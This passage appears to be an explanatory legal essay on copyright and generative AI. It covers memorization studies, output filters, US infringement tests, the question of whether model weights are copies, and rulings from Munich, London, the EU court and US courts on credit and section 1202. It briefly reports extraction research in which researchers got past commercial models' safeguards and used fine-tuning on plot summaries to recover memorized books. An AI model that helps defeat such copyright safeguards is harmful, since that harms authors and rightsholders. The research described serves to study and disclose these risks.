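One of the researchers, the law professor Mark Lemley, used to represent Meta in *Kadrey*, which gives him no obvious reason to exaggerate what Llama has memorized. He discloses that work in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models* (2026), where he and Cooper predict that courts will treat a model as containing a copy of a work only if the work is easy to extract.

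### Four commercial models

Open-weight models lack the safeguards that companies build into commercial services, so the Llama result doesn't show what a paying customer could get from those services. Ahmed and colleagues tested four commercial models in August and September 2025. They gave each one the opening of a book, asked it to continue exactly as in the original, and kept asking for more. They compared the output with the book and counted only long stretches of nearly identical text.

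When asked directly, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro produced 76.8% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* this way, and xAI's Grok 3 produced 70.3%. The researchers had to overcome safeguards to get text from the other two models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1.

*Harry Potter* was an extreme case. The researchers tested eleven books still in copyright, and most of their experiments recovered 10% or less. They mostly chose books that Llama was known to have memorized heavily, so they would probably have recovered less from a typical novel. But they used a simple procedure and don't claim to have extracted as much as possible.

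The researchers told the four companies about the procedure in September 2025 and waited 90 days before publishing. The procedure still worked on some of the systems when that period ended. All four companies have since released newer models, which may behave differently.

These results support OpenAI's use of the word "generally", since most of the text of most books couldn't be extracted, but they contradict the rest of its claim. Three-quarters of a novel is a nontrivial portion, and it would be odd to call Google's leading model of 2025 poorly constructed.

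### The dispute over *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*

In March 2026, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues reported in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek-V3.1 could reproduce up to 85% to 90% of some copyrighted books after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of text.

The researchers fine-tuned each model to expand plot summaries into full prose, for example with Haruki Murakami's novels and summaries of them. They then split a book that was not in the fine-tuning text into excerpts of a few hundred words. GPT-4o summarised each excerpt at about half its length, and the fine-tuned model expanded each summary 100 times in the author's style. The researchers then calculated "coverage", the share of the book's words that fell within a run of at least five words that also appeared in at least one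 output.

The fine-tuning experiments had two main results, one of which is disputed. The fine-tuned models sometimes reproduced very long passages word for word. One reproduced more than 400 words of Joan Didion's *Slouching Towards Bethlehem*, and the longest match exceeded 460 words. Fine-tuning on Murakami alone also led the model to reproduce text by more than 30 other authors, which it must have memorized in its original training. In tests on *The Handmaid's Tale*, fine-tuning on Virginia Woolf's novels, which are out of copyright, worked about as well as fine-tuning on Murakami's, but fine-tuning on machine-written stories worked much less well.

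Cooper accepts these long matches, and notes that researchers had already extracted pieces of *New York Times* articles from ChatGPT by fine-tuning it. But Cooper thinks the measurement can't support the paper's headline figure of 85% to 90%. Lawyers and potential plaintiffs had begun asking about the paper, and Cooper published the critique in September 2026 because people were planning to cite the figure in court.

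The first objection is that a five-word match is far below the accepted minimum. With 100 attempts at every excerpt and the whole book to match against, some short matches are bound to occur by chance. If a phrase appears six times in the book, one chance match counts all six occurrences. In 24 of the 243 combinations of book and model, coverage was between 20% and 51% even though no output matched its own excerpt for more than 20 words.

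The second objection is that the summary may give away the book's wording. Cooper imagines a summary that mentions Frodo, his companion Sam and a walk down to the marsh. A good model could write "Frodo and Sam went down to the marsh" from that alone. If those eight words are in the book, they count as memorized. The researchers discounted runs of five or more words that appeared in the prompt, but this would not exclude the sentence, because the summary arranged the words differently. According to Cooper, the code for GPT-4o also included an instruction to use every sentence of the summary in order, which makes such matches more likely.

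Cooper wanted the researchers to run the same procedure on books published after the models were trained. The models can't have memorized those, so any coverage would have to come from chance or from the summaries.

A revised version of the paper by Liu and colleagues doesn't mention Cooper's critique, but it contains results that bear on both objections. It breaks the covered words down by the length of the match they belong to:

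| Length of match | Fine-tuned on Murakami, tested on other authors | Fine-tuned and tested on the same author |
|---|---|---|
| 5–9 words | 76.6% | 89.8% |
| 10–19 words | 11.7% | 6.7% |
| 20–49 words | 6.1% | 1.8% |
| 50 words or more | 5.6% | 1.7% |

These figures support Cooper's first objection. Average coverage in the Murakami experiment was 48.5%, so matches of 50 words or more made up only about 3% of the average book. In the same-author experiment they made up less than 1%. The share was much higher for a few books. GPT-4o reproduced 68.9% of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline* in matches of at least 50 words, and 43.6% each of *The Hunger Games* and *Twilight*.

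The revised version also estimates how much coverage arises by chance, by comparing each book with text that the models wrote from summaries of unrelated books. Coverage averaged 11.1%. This figure excludes overlap caused by details in the prompt, because a summary of an unrelated book doesn't contain the right names and events. An older experiment suggests a higher baseline. When the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on machine-written stories and tested it on *The Handmaid's Tale*, coverage was 19.4%, although the longest match in any one output was 18 words.

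In another new test for leakage from the summaries, the researchers checked whether models produced longer matches when the summary shared more words with the excerpt, and found almost no relationship. This is useful evidence, but the test uses only the longest match for each excerpt, and most of the coverage comes from short matches. The location of the long matches is better evidence that they didn't come from the summaries. About 40% of GPT-4o's matches longer than 20 words came from a different part of the book than the one summarized, so the summary could hardly have supplied their wording.

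Cooper is right that the headline figure mixes real extraction with an unknown amount of chance and leakage, so it isn't a reliable measure of the share of a book that a model has memorized. The long matches are still strong evidence that these models memorized parts of many books and most of a few.

The researchers also suggested that users could get copies good enough to replace the originals "with little effort". Cooper estimates that the GPT-4o tests alone cost about $11,500, or roughly $140 for each of the 81 books, which is much more than buying a copy. The output was scattered fragments mixed with other text, and someone would need the original book to write the summaries and put the fragments in order.

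Some customers of companies that sell writing tools fine-tune models to imitate an author they admire. A narrower and more convincing concern is that such a customer could publish a long passage from that author's existing work without recognising it.

The paper also adds evidence that exposure to a text affects how much of it models reproduce. Coverage was higher for books with more ratings on the website Goodreads (a correlation of 0.70), and the three models largely memorized the same words. Online quotation may not explain all of the memorization, because about 13% of the extracted passages longer than 150 words were missing from two very large collections of web text, even when the researchers ignored differences in case and punctuation. The researchers suspect that the models were trained on complete pirated copies, since 80 of the 81 books were available in pirated collections. That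 is plausible, but the evidence is circumstantial because the two collections of web text don't cover the whole web.

### Copying that nobody asked for

Most people who use chatbots aren't trying to extract copyrighted text. *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models* (Aerni, Rando et al., 2024) examines how much existing text popular chatbots reproduce in ordinary tasks, such as writing a letter or a tutorial. Up to 15% of the chatbots' text overlapped with snippets on the internet, and in the worst cases an entire output could be found online. Text that people wrote for the same tasks overlapped far less.

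The 15% figure includes any match of at least 50 characters, or only about ten words, so it is not comparable with the results for whole books. Many of these matches will be stock phrases, but the figure suggests that models rely on ready-made wording more than people do.

Two figures from 2026 suggest that long unrequested copies are rare. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-4o, without fine-tuning, the same detailed summaries of 81 books. No match was longer than 26 words, which is below the accepted minimum, and average coverage was 7.4%, less than they estimated would occur by chance. The test was fairly demanding, since the prompts described real passages closely and asked for the author's style, but it covered only one model, which OpenAI has long since replaced.

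OpenAI's expert in the *New York Times* case reported 24 verbatim outputs in 20 million chats, or about one in 830,000. At that rate, a hundred million chats a day would produce about 120 verbatim outputs. The expert was working for the defendant. The case was also about news articles, so the count may be a poor guide to poems or song lyrics, which people are more likely to request in full.

### What technical measures can prevent

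Developers can reduce memorization by removing duplicate text from the training data. Katherine Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, found one 61-word sentence more than 60,000 times in a widely used collection of web pages. Models trained on the collection without its duplicates output memorized text about a tenth as often.

Removing duplicates from training data works best on boilerplate and copied web pages. It works less well on a famous novel, because thousands of otherwise different reviews and essays quote its sentences, and removing whole duplicate pages leaves those quotations in place. Developers also repeat some texts on purpose, as OpenAI did with Wikipedia when it trained GPT-3. Models, particularly large ones, can even memorize a text that appears only once.

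After a model's initial training, developers teach it to refuse requests for long copyrighted passages. This changes what the model outputs but doesn't necessarily remove what it has memorized. Liu and colleagues could see this in Llama 3.1 405B because Meta published it both before and after training it to follow instructions. The earlier version reached 92% coverage of one book, with a match of up to 2,680 words. Cooper showed that coverage is a flawed measure, but a match that long is not a coincidence. The later version's coverage was only 10.5% to 24.5% across the books tested, but fine-tuning it on Murakami raised coverage to between 49.7% and 80.3%.

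An output filter is a separate program that compares the model's text with a collection of known works and blocks a match before the user sees it. Google's service sometimes did this in the same experiments, returning an empty answer with the code "RECITATION", the title of the book and the position of the match. Liu and colleagues infer that Google keeps copies of those books for the comparison, although a table of digital fingerprints might be enough.

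A filter can block long exact copies of the works it has on file, but not copies of works that nobody has added, and it has no effect on a model that someone runs on their own computer without it. The developer also has to decide how long a match must be before the filter blocks it. A filter that blocks every five-word match will block "two cups on the table" and much of ordinary English, while one that blocks only exact matches of 50 tokens will miss a copy in which a word changes every few lines.

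None of these measures prevents paraphrase. Blocking exact matches doesn't catch text that has been reworded, and removing duplicate pages doesn't remove an argument that a model learned from a single paper. The AI-written "resonance graph" proposal, which gave a published method new names, would have passed any filter that compares wording. A developer could build a filter that compares meaning, but it would have trouble telling a stolen method from two newspapers' accounts of the same election. It would also block a lot of writing that copyright deliberately permits.

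## When generated text, or the model itself, is an infringing copy

A court has to decide whether the text two works share belongs to the author, which a filter can't determine by counting shared words. US courts do this in three steps. The rightsholder first has to prove that the defendant copied the work. The court then sets aside everything in the work that copyright doesn't protect, and finally compares what is left with the later text.

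### How a court judges one output

Rightsholders seldom have direct evidence of copying, so courts let them prove it indirectly, by showing that the defendant had access to the work and that the two texts are alike in ways that coincidence doesn't easily explain. For a language model, access usually means that the work was in the training data or that the chatbot fetched it from the web. Developers rarely publish their training data, but a judge can order them to disclose it to the rightsholder. A long exact match also helps to prove access, because it is very unlikely to occur by coincidence.

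Copying alone isn't infringement. The court next sets aside what copyright doesn't protect, including facts, ideas, stock phrases and stock scenes, such as the detective who drinks alone. It also sets aside wording that hardly anyone could avoid, under the merger rule that Authors Alliance invoked in the *ROSS* case. This step excludes most of a weather report but very little of a poem.

The final comparison depends on where the rightsholder sues. As Lemley and Cooper explain, courts in California first compare the two works objectively and then ask how an ordinary reader would respond to them. Courts in New York ask whether the defendant took too much of what pleases a lay audience. Neither test requires identical wording, so an output can infringe even if a plagiarism checker finds no match. (Lemley isn't an admirer of these tests. In 2010 he published an article about them called "Our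 Bizarre System for Proving Copyright Infringement".)

### Summaries, sequels and imitations

Only the rightsholder may authorise a derivative work, and some authors have argued that a model trained on their books is itself a derivative work, or that each of its outputs is. Courts have largely rejected both claims, according to Lemley and Cooper. Judge Chhabria called the first one "nonsensical" at an early stage of *Kadrey*, and in May 2026 a New York judge dismissed a similar claim about the outputs of a music generator. A derivative work must contain expression substantially similar to the original's, the same test that applies to a copy, so a letter about a boiler isn't a derivative work of *Harry Potter* just because the model that wrote it trained on both novels and letters.

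Whether a summary infringes depends largely on what the original author invented. A summary of a history book can repeat its account of events, but a detailed summary of a novel can copy protected expression without repeating any of the novel's sentences. In 1993 the federal appeals court in New York ruled against a guidebook that retold the plot of the television series *Twin Peaks* in detail.

A sequel usually reuses characters as well as plot. Courts protect characters that are distinctive enough, so a new story about them can infringe even if its plot is entirely new.

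Imitating only an author's style does not infringe copyright in US law. If a user asks for a fishing story in the manner of Ernest Hemingway, the model may use short sentences and a stoic old man. To infringe, the story would have to take more, such as the particular sequence of events in *The Old Man and the Sea*. If styles could be owned, the first writer of hard-boiled detective fiction could have charged everyone who wrote it later. But a model asked to imitate a style may also copy text. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, fine-tuned models that expanded summaries in an author's manner sometimes reproduced hundreds of words of real books.

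European law may allow less imitation. Scharrenberg and Sun (2026), in *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models*, argue that EU copyright can cover stylistic choices, narrative structure and how an author elaborates a story. They used a language model to score how closely other models' writing resembled historical Dutch literature in these respects. Scores rose after they fine-tuned the models on the books, but the models' writing showed some similarity even before that, so the score probably also reflects resemblances unrelated to copying. Scharrenberg and Sun acknowledge that legal experts would need to check whether a high score corresponds to infringement.

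### One paragraph and three outputs

Suppose the *Ellerby Gazette*, an invented local newspaper, publishes this 60-word item. Its reporter got the story by persuading an engineer to hand over an unpublished inspection report.

> Ellerby Bridge closed on Tuesday after an inspection found cracks in two of its steel hangers. The 1931 bridge will stay shut until March. Shopkeepers on the east bank, whose trade already suffered in a wet summer, face a winter separated from their customers on the other side. The council promised a free ferry.

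A user asks a chatbot what happened to the bridge. The first possible answer is nearly verbatim:

> Ellerby Bridge closed Tuesday after an inspection found cracks in two steel hangers. The bridge, which opened in 1931, will stay shut until March. Shopkeepers on the east bank, whose trade already suffered in a wet summer, face a winter with customers cut off on the other side. The council has promised a free ferry.

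The second is a close paraphrase:

Ellerby Bridge has closed after an inspection found cracks in two of its steel supports. The 1931 bridge won't reopen before March. Traders on the eastern side, already hurt by a rainy summer, can expect to spend the winter cut off from customers across the water. The council says it will run a free ferry.

The third gives the same facts in new words:

Ellerby's council will run a free ferry until its 1931 bridge reopens in March. The bridge closed on Tuesday because inspectors found cracks in two steel hangers. Businesses east of the river, which already had a poor summer because of the rain, are likely to lose customers.

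The *Gazette* could prove copying by showing that the chatbot had fetched its page. The court would then set aside the facts: the closure, the cracks, the bridge's age, the reopening date, the bad summer and the ferry. It would also discount plain wording such as "found cracks in two steel hangers", since there are few other ways to put it. That leaves the joke about brides and buses, the "bruised" shopkeepers, the image of customers waving from the far bank, and perhaps the order in which the reporter arranged all this.

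The near-verbatim answer keeps 56 of the 60 words and everything in the paragraph that the *Gazette* owns, so it almost certainly infringes unless a defence such as fair use applies. Its longest unbroken match is only 33 words, so a filter looking for 50 identical tokens in a row would probably let it through.

The close paraphrase is a harder case. It never repeats more than six words in a row, but it keeps the joke, the image and the order of the sentences. In *Nihon Keizai Shimbun v. Comline* (1999), the federal appeals court in New York found that most of the English abstracts of Japanese news articles in the case infringed, because they closely followed the originals' structure and expression. By that reasoning, the paraphrase probably infringes too. A defendant would reply that one joke and one image in a short news item are too little for copyright to protect, and a judge might agree.

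The answer in new words doesn't infringe. It takes every fact in the paragraph and drops everything else.

The results for plagiarism are different. Imagine that the user puts each answer, unchanged, into an article or essay under their own name.

| Answer | Infringes copyright? | Plagiarism without credit? | Plagiarism if the user credits the *Gazette*? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly verbatim | Almost certainly | Yes | No, provided quotation marks show whose words they are |
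| Close paraphrase | Probably | Yes | Usually not, though many teachers would object to wording this close |
| Same facts in new words | No | Yes in a university, unclear in a newsroom | No |

In every row, crediting the source changes the verdict on plagiarism but not on copyright. New wording protects the user from an infringement claim, but a professor who learned where the facts came from would still expect a citation, because a reporter had to work to uncover them. If the council had announced the closure in a press release, hardly anyone would expect the user to credit the *Gazette* for the third answer.

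### Rulings on novels and song lyrics

Most disputes over outputs haven't reached a final judgment in the United States. Lemley and Cooper counted more than a hundred pending lawsuits over generative AI. Most are about training, but in a growing number the plaintiffs also claim that outputs resemble the originals.

In October 2025 Judge Stein refused to dismiss the novelists' claim that ChatGPT's outputs infringed their books. One output was a summary of George R. R. Martin's *A Game of Thrones*. Stein thought a reader who compared only the protected parts could find the summary substantially similar to the novel, because it conveyed the plot, characters and themes. At that stage he only had to decide whether the claim was plausible, and he left fair use for later.

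The ruling follows from the *Twin Peaks* decision, but it would be alarming if it settled the question, because encyclopedias and reviews retell plots too. A summary of a few hundred words can't replace a novel of nearly 300,000, so OpenAI has a reasonable argument that such summaries do little harm to sales and are fair use. The argument would be weaker for a chatbot that retold every chapter at length. In April 2025, Stein had also let the *New York Times* proceed with claims that outputs were too similar to its articles.

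Song lyrics are an easier case for rightsholders because they are short enough for a chatbot to output in full and contain very little fact. Music publishers including Concord sued Anthropic in 2023 because Claude had reproduced lyrics. In January 2025 Anthropic agreed to keep its filters against lyrics and to apply them to new models. Judge Eumi Lee approved that agreement, so she did not have to decide at that point whether the earlier outputs infringed. A German court has given the clearest ruling on machine-generated lyrics, which covered the model itself as well as its outputs.

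### Whether a model can be a copy

A model generates text only after someone prompts it, but if the model itself is a copy of a book, the developer may have infringed before then.

Cooper and Grimmelmann argue that a model that has memorized a text is a copy of it. Under the US Copyright Act, any physical object that stores a work can be a copy, whatever the storage method, as long as people can view or reproduce the work from it, directly or with a machine. A hard drive that stores model weights is a physical object. If a model outputs several pages of a novel in response to a short prompt, the information needed to produce those pages must be in the weights, because it wasn't in the prompt. Nobody can point to the weights that hold a particular sentence, but a copy doesn't have to be readable by eye, and a song stored as an MP3 file isn't.

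One example is a *New York Times* investigation into New York City's taxi licences. GPT-4 continued the article for several paragraphs with only scattered changes, such as "medallions" where the newspaper had "cabs". OpenAI called prompts like the *Times*'s a misuse of its product. The economist Tyler Cowen mocked the newspaper's lawsuit by saying that a toothpick also contains the day's lead article, if you measure its length precisely enough and translate the number into English. On this view, the person who prompts the model is responsible for the copy, as the person who measures the toothpick would be.

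The toothpick comparison fails because the person with the ruler must already know the article to find it, so all the information comes from the choice of where to measure. By contrast, a user who types the opening of a memorized article gets back sentences they didn't supply and may never have seen. Cooper and Grimmelmann also reject the idea that a model is a neutral tool like a video recorder, because it is much better at producing the texts it memorized than other texts of the same length. They don't say whether such a copy is lawful, which would depend on fair use, among other things.

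Two years later, Cooper took a more cautious position with Lemley. They accept that memorized text is in the weights, but expect courts to call it a copy only if it is easy to extract. Under that test, Llama 3.1 70B would contain a copy of the first *Harry Potter* novel, but not of *Sandman Slim*, a fantasy novel they also tested, because the model never reproduced it even after thousands of attempts.

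The difficult works fall between those two. Lemley and Cooper imagine a passage that a model generates once in a thousand attempts. That can't be luck, since models generate comparable passages from books they weren't trained on with a probability of at most about one in ten quadrillion. But the other 999 outputs aren't stored in the model, so it seems strange to say that the passage is. Lemley and Cooper compare the model in such cases to a set of ingredients rather than a meal.

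How often a passage appears also depends on how someone runs the model. Suppose a model gives each correct token of a 50-token passage a probability of 87%. If the sampling program chooses tokens at random according to their probabilities, the chance of getting the whole passage is

$$0.87^{50} \approx 0.001$$

or one in a thousand. At temperature zero, the same model produces the passage every time, because each correct token is also the most probable one. Lemley and Cooper would therefore group many passages with one-in-a-thousand odds with *Harry Potter*, because a simple change of settings retrieves them reliably. Their ingredients argument applies to passages that no such method brings out.

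They acknowledge that, under this test, a model could be lawful on the day a company releases it and infringing a year later with the same weights, because researchers keep finding better ways to extract text. Courts could avoid this problem by treating memorized text as a copy whether or not anyone can extract it, but they would then have to deal with copies that nobody can detect. US courts haven't yet had to choose between these views, and the wording of the statute won't help them much. Read literally, a work is fixed under the statute only if the author authorized the fixation, so no unauthorized copy could ever count as a copy.

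If the model is a copy, each download of an open-weight model makes another copy, while a company that keeps its weights on its own servers makes far fewer. Lemley and Cooper see no good policy reason to treat open models more harshly. A court can also order a defendant to destroy infringing copies, as the *Times* has asked in its case against OpenAI. Removing a single book from a trained model is very difficult.

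Developers could still argue that the copying is fair use, or that a passage nobody can practically retrieve is too trivial to matter. Lemley and Cooper would prefer a rule based only on whether a model's outputs infringe, regardless of what the model contains. That rule would fit the purpose of copyright better, since a copy that never reaches a reader doesn't reduce the author's sales. Adopting it would require Congress to change the law, or courts to interpret it loosely.

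### Munich and London disagree

On November 11, 2025, the Munich Regional Court ruled against OpenAI in a case brought by GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for songwriters. ChatGPT had reproduced lyrics from nine well-known German songs in response to simple prompts. The court found that OpenAI had infringed copyright both through the lyrics memorized in the model and through their reproduction in the outputs.

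Scharrenberg and Sun explain that the court considered it irrelevant that the model held the lyrics as probabilities and not as readable text. The court also found that Europe's exception for text and data mining didn't protect OpenAI, because it covers copies that a developer makes while preparing and analysing data, not a model that keeps the lyrics. OpenAI argued that users were responsible for what they prompted, but the court held OpenAI responsible because it had chosen the training data and designed the system that determined what the model could reproduce.

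A week earlier, the High Court in London had decided *Getty Images v. Stability AI*. Getty, a photo agency, said that Stability had trained its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on millions of Getty's pictures. By the end of the trial, Getty had dropped its main claims about outputs and about training, which hadn't taken place in Britain. It still argued that the model was an infringing copy and that Stability had brought it into the country. Judge Joanna Smith accepted that something intangible, like a set of weights, can be an infringing copy, but held that this model wasn't one because it didn't store or reproduce the photographs.

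The two courts had very different evidence. GEMA could show that ChatGPT produced lyrics after a simple request, while the London judgment records evidence that one training image has only a limited effect on the model's weights. Both results would be correct under Lemley and Cooper's test if the lyrics were easy to extract and Getty's photographs weren't. The courts' reasoning is harder to reconcile, because the Munich court asked whether the work could be recovered from the model, while the London court paid more attention to whether the model stored it.

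In July 2026 the Munich court repeated its view in a case about music, ruling for GEMA against Suno, an American company whose system generates songs from short descriptions. It ordered Suno to pay damages (Rath, 2026, *Klage der Gema*) and banned outputs that closely imitate six German songs (The Munich Eye, *Munich Court Rules Against Suno in AI Music Copyright Dispute with GEMA*). The court compared the model to JPEG and MP3 files, which discard some detail but still hold the picture or the song. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) says that this directly contradicts the *Getty* ruling. The Munich judges also wrote 30 pages on American fair use and concluded that Suno's training in the United States had infringed, partly because Suno had got around YouTube's download restrictions to get the songs.

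Neither of the November 2025 rulings is final. OpenAI's appeal in Germany was still pending when Lemley and Cooper published their article in November 2026. In London, Getty took its case to the Court of Appeal that same month. That appeal concerns whether Stable Diffusion is an infringing copy, and it can't settle whether training in Britain needs permission because Getty dropped its claim about training (Pinsent Masons, *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*).

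### *Like Company v. Google*

The Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, could eventually set a common rule for national courts such as Munich's. Its first case on generative AI, *Like Company v. Google*, is mostly about outputs. Like Company runs Hungarian news websites, one of which had reported on a singer's plan to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. When a user asked Google's chatbot about the story, the chatbot's answer was partly identical to the article, according to the court's *Summary of the request for a preliminary ruling* (2025). Like Company sued under a right that the EU gives press publishers over online use of their publications. This right is separate from the journalist's copyright and doesn't cover links or very short extracts.

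The Hungarian court sent four questions to the EU Court of Justice, two about chatbot answers and two about training. Specialists doubted from the start that the training questions belonged in the case. The European Copyright Society, a group of legal scholars, said the facts in the reference were unclear and urged caution. Wolters Kluwer's *Do AI models dream of dolphins in lake Balaton?* described the connection between training and the facts of the case as "spurious at best". A chatbot that looks up an article on the web can repeat its wording even if the article was never in the training data.

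One of the court's advisers agreed on November 3, 2026. Szpunar (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, recommended that the judges decline to answer the training questions because nothing showed that Google had trained its models on Like Company's articles. But he thinks a chatbot that retrieves news articles and reuses them in its answers can, in some circumstances, infringe publishers' rights, which do not cover facts. Rijo (2026), in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*, identifies two such circumstances: the answer follows the article so closely that readers can skip it, or the chatbot gets past a paywall.

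The third answer about Ellerby Bridge could be a difficult case. It takes only facts from the *Gazette*, yet it would let most readers skip the paper just as the near-verbatim answer would. If facts remain free for anyone to use, the publisher can't prove infringement just by showing that it lost readers, and must also show that the chatbot took some of its wording or arrangement.

Reuters' *Setback for Google as EU court adviser warns AI chatbot may breach* (2026) describes the opinion as bad news for Google, which is true of the part about chatbot answers. Szpunar's comments on training, which he reserves the right to revise in a later case, are more favorable to developers. He thinks training involves making copies, but he sees no conflict between allowing it under the text-mining exception and the international limits on copyright exceptions.

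Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, counted 34 assumptions about the market in the opinion, 18 of them without a source. The most important is that publishers can bargain with companies like Google, which no competition authority has found. A right to refuse is of little use to a small publisher that can't risk disappearing from Google's results. The opinion doesn't bind the judges, who have yet to rule (EconoTimes, *EU Court Adviser Says Gemini Answers May Breach Press Publishers' Rights*, 2026).

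## Whether the law protects an author's credit

No US statute forbids plagiarism, and Lemley and Ouellette want to keep it that way. But credit has some legal protection. Trademark law bans certain false claims about where a product came from, and a 1998 statute makes it illegal, in some circumstances, to remove an author's name from a work. Many other countries give authors a right to be named, and some licences make credit a condition of copying. How far each of these protections extends depends largely on whether someone took the author's wording or only the ideas.

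### *Dastar* and trademark law

In 1948 Dwight Eisenhower published *Crusade in Europe*, his account of the Second World War. Twentieth Century Fox acquired the television rights and commissioned a 26-part documentary series, which first aired in 1949. The copyright in the series expired in 1977 because Fox had not renewed it, so anyone could then copy the footage.

In 1995 a company called Dastar bought tapes of the series, cut it to about half its length, added new titles and chapter introductions, and removed the references to Eisenhower's book. It sold the result as *World War II Campaigns in Europe* and named its own people as the producers. Fox sued Dastar for, among other things, "reverse passing off", or selling someone else's product as one's own. The Lanham Act, the federal trademark statute, prohibits a "false designation of origin" that is likely to confuse buyers.

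The Supreme Court rejected that claim 8–0 in *Dastar v. Twentieth Century Fox* (2003). Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that the "origin" of goods means whoever produced the physical product, not the author of the ideas or expression in it. Dastar had made the videotapes, so its label was accurate in that sense. If it had bought Fox's tapes and put its name on the boxes, Fox would have had a case.

Scalia worried that a duty to give credit would limit the public's freedom to copy works whose copyright had expired. A trademark claim for missing credit would create "a species of mutant copyright law" with no end date. He also doubted that anyone could say whom to credit. The film *Carmen Jones* was based on a musical by Oscar Hammerstein, which was based on Bizet's opera, which was based on a story by Prosper Mérimée. Scalia refused to require "this search for the source of the Nile and all its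 tributaries". A copier who named the earlier creators might also face a different trademark suit for implying that they endorsed the copy.

*Carmen Jones* drew on a handful of known works, while a paragraph generated from a model's weights may draw on thousands of unknown ones. The Nile objection, that a work's origins can be too hard to trace, is therefore even stronger for most machine-written text. It is weak when a chatbot fetches a single newspaper article and restates it, because the software has the article's address.

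Fox eventually won on other grounds, when the courts found that Dastar had infringed the copyright in Eisenhower's book. Scalia also left open a claim for false advertising if a company led buyers to think that a copied video was quite different from the original. Such a claim would punish deception of the buyer, the harm that Posner thought central to plagiarism, but only in advertising.

Trademark law has been more useful to publishers who object to false credit. In December 2025, Judge Stein let the publisher Ziff Davis pursue a claim that OpenAI had weakened its famous brands by attaching them to text that Ziff Davis didn't produce, according to Sookman (2025) in *Ziff Davis v OpenAI key copyright litigation ruling*. A magazine may therefore have a trademark claim when a chatbot credits it with a review it never published, but not when the chatbot repeats a real review and leaves out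 the magazine's name.

### Section 1202

The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 (DMCA) comes closer to protecting credit. At the time, people often stripped identifying details from digital files to save bandwidth. According to Skadden's *Digital Millennium Copyright Act Claims in AI-Training Cases* (2024), Congress thought that keeping these details would help show who had created and owned a work and make licensing easier.

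The Act calls these details copyright management information, or CMI. Crouch (2024), in *Raw Story v. OpenAI*, lists titles, the names of authors and owners, copyright notices, terms of use and other identifying information that accompanies copies of a work. A newspaper article's headline and byline count.

Section 1202(b) prohibits removing or altering CMI without permission, and also prohibits distributing works while knowing that someone has removed it. Most of the claims against AI companies concern removal. The claimant has to prove two things about the defendant's state of mind:

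- the defendant removed the information intentionally;
- the defendant knew, or had reasonable grounds to know, that the removal would "induce, enable, facilitate or conceal" a copyright infringement.

A publisher whose software accidentally drops a photographer's name does not meet the first condition. Someone who deliberately takes the author's name off a 1920 novel meets the first condition but not the second, because the US copyright has expired and there is no infringement to conceal. A student who quotes two sentences from a historian, deletes her name and hands them in has plagiarised, but if the quotation is fair use, there is again no infringement to conceal, and section 1202 gives the historian no claim.

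The second condition also makes fair use matter in cases that seem to be about credit. In June 2025 Judge Chhabria rejected the authors' claim that Meta had removed copyright notices from their books before training on them. He had already ruled that the training was fair use, so the removal couldn't have concealed an infringement. A publisher with evidence of infringing outputs could still argue that the removal helped conceal them.

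To address this gap, the U.S. Copyright Office's 2019 report *Authors, Attribution, and Integrity* suggested that Congress consider a new claim against people who knowingly remove such details to hide who the author is. The claim wouldn't require proof of any link to infringement. Congress hasn't adopted it.

A court may award between $2,500 and $25,000 for each violation of section 1202 without proof of loss. If a developer stripped the bylines from 2,000 articles, the damages would be between $5 million and $50 million at one violation per article. If the developer did this separately for three training collections and the court counted each removal, the range would be $15 million to $150 million. Ordinary infringement of 2,000 works would cost $1.5 million at the usual minimum of $750 each. Most courts also let owners sue under section 1202 without registering their works first, which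 helps news sites that publish dozens of articles a day and register few of them.

### How a byline disappears

A web page contains menus, advertisements and a copyright notice as well as an article. To collect GPT-2's training text, OpenAI used two programs, Dragnet and Newspaper, designed to extract the main text of a page. If such a program omits the byline, the model trains on the article without its author's name.

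News publishers call this removal of bylines intentional. A developer can answer that it wanted to remove clutter, not bylines in particular. That answer is weaker if the developer kept using the program knowing that it routinely dropped them. Publishers will find it harder to prove that the developer had reason to expect the removal to result in infringement.

### *Raw Story* and *The Intercept* in the trial courts

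Two news websites, Raw Story and AlterNet, sued OpenAI in February 2024. Together they had published more than 400,000 articles and columns. They alleged that three of OpenAI's training collections included thousands of these pieces without authors' names, titles or copyright details, and that ChatGPT had therefore not been trained to supply those details in its answers.

The plaintiffs in *Raw Story v OpenAI* didn't sue for copyright infringement. Sookman (2024), in *Copyright management information insights from Raw Story v OpenAI*, thinks this was a tactic to avoid the fair use defence. If so, Judge Chhabria's ruling against the authors who sued Meta suggests the tactic may not work.

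OpenAI argued that the publishers had suffered no injury. Federal courts can hear a case only if the plaintiff has suffered a concrete injury or faces a substantial risk of one, even when the defendant has broken a statute. To decide whether an injury is concrete, the Supreme Court asks whether it closely resembles a harm that American courts have traditionally recognised.

Judge Colleen McMahon (2024) agreed with OpenAI and dismissed *Raw Story Media, Inc. v. OpenAI, Inc.* that November. The publishers had compared the removal of their details to interference with property. McMahon replied that section 1202 doesn't give them control over their articles, since a company could copy every article without breaching the section as long as it left the details attached. She wrote that Congress had wanted to prevent fraud and misinformation in the electronic marketplace, and that the publishers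 hadn't alleged that ChatGPT had given anyone a copy without those details.

The publishers also wanted an order requiring OpenAI to delete the stripped articles, because ChatGPT might reproduce them in future. OpenAI conceded that this would be a recognised kind of harm. McMahon thought the risk was remote, given how much text the model had trained on. (The few verbatim outputs that OpenAI's expert later found in the *New York Times* case fit her guess.)

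The judge thought the publishers were really objecting to OpenAI's use of their articles without paying, which section 1202 doesn't address. She let them ask for permission to file an improved complaint but doubted that it would help.

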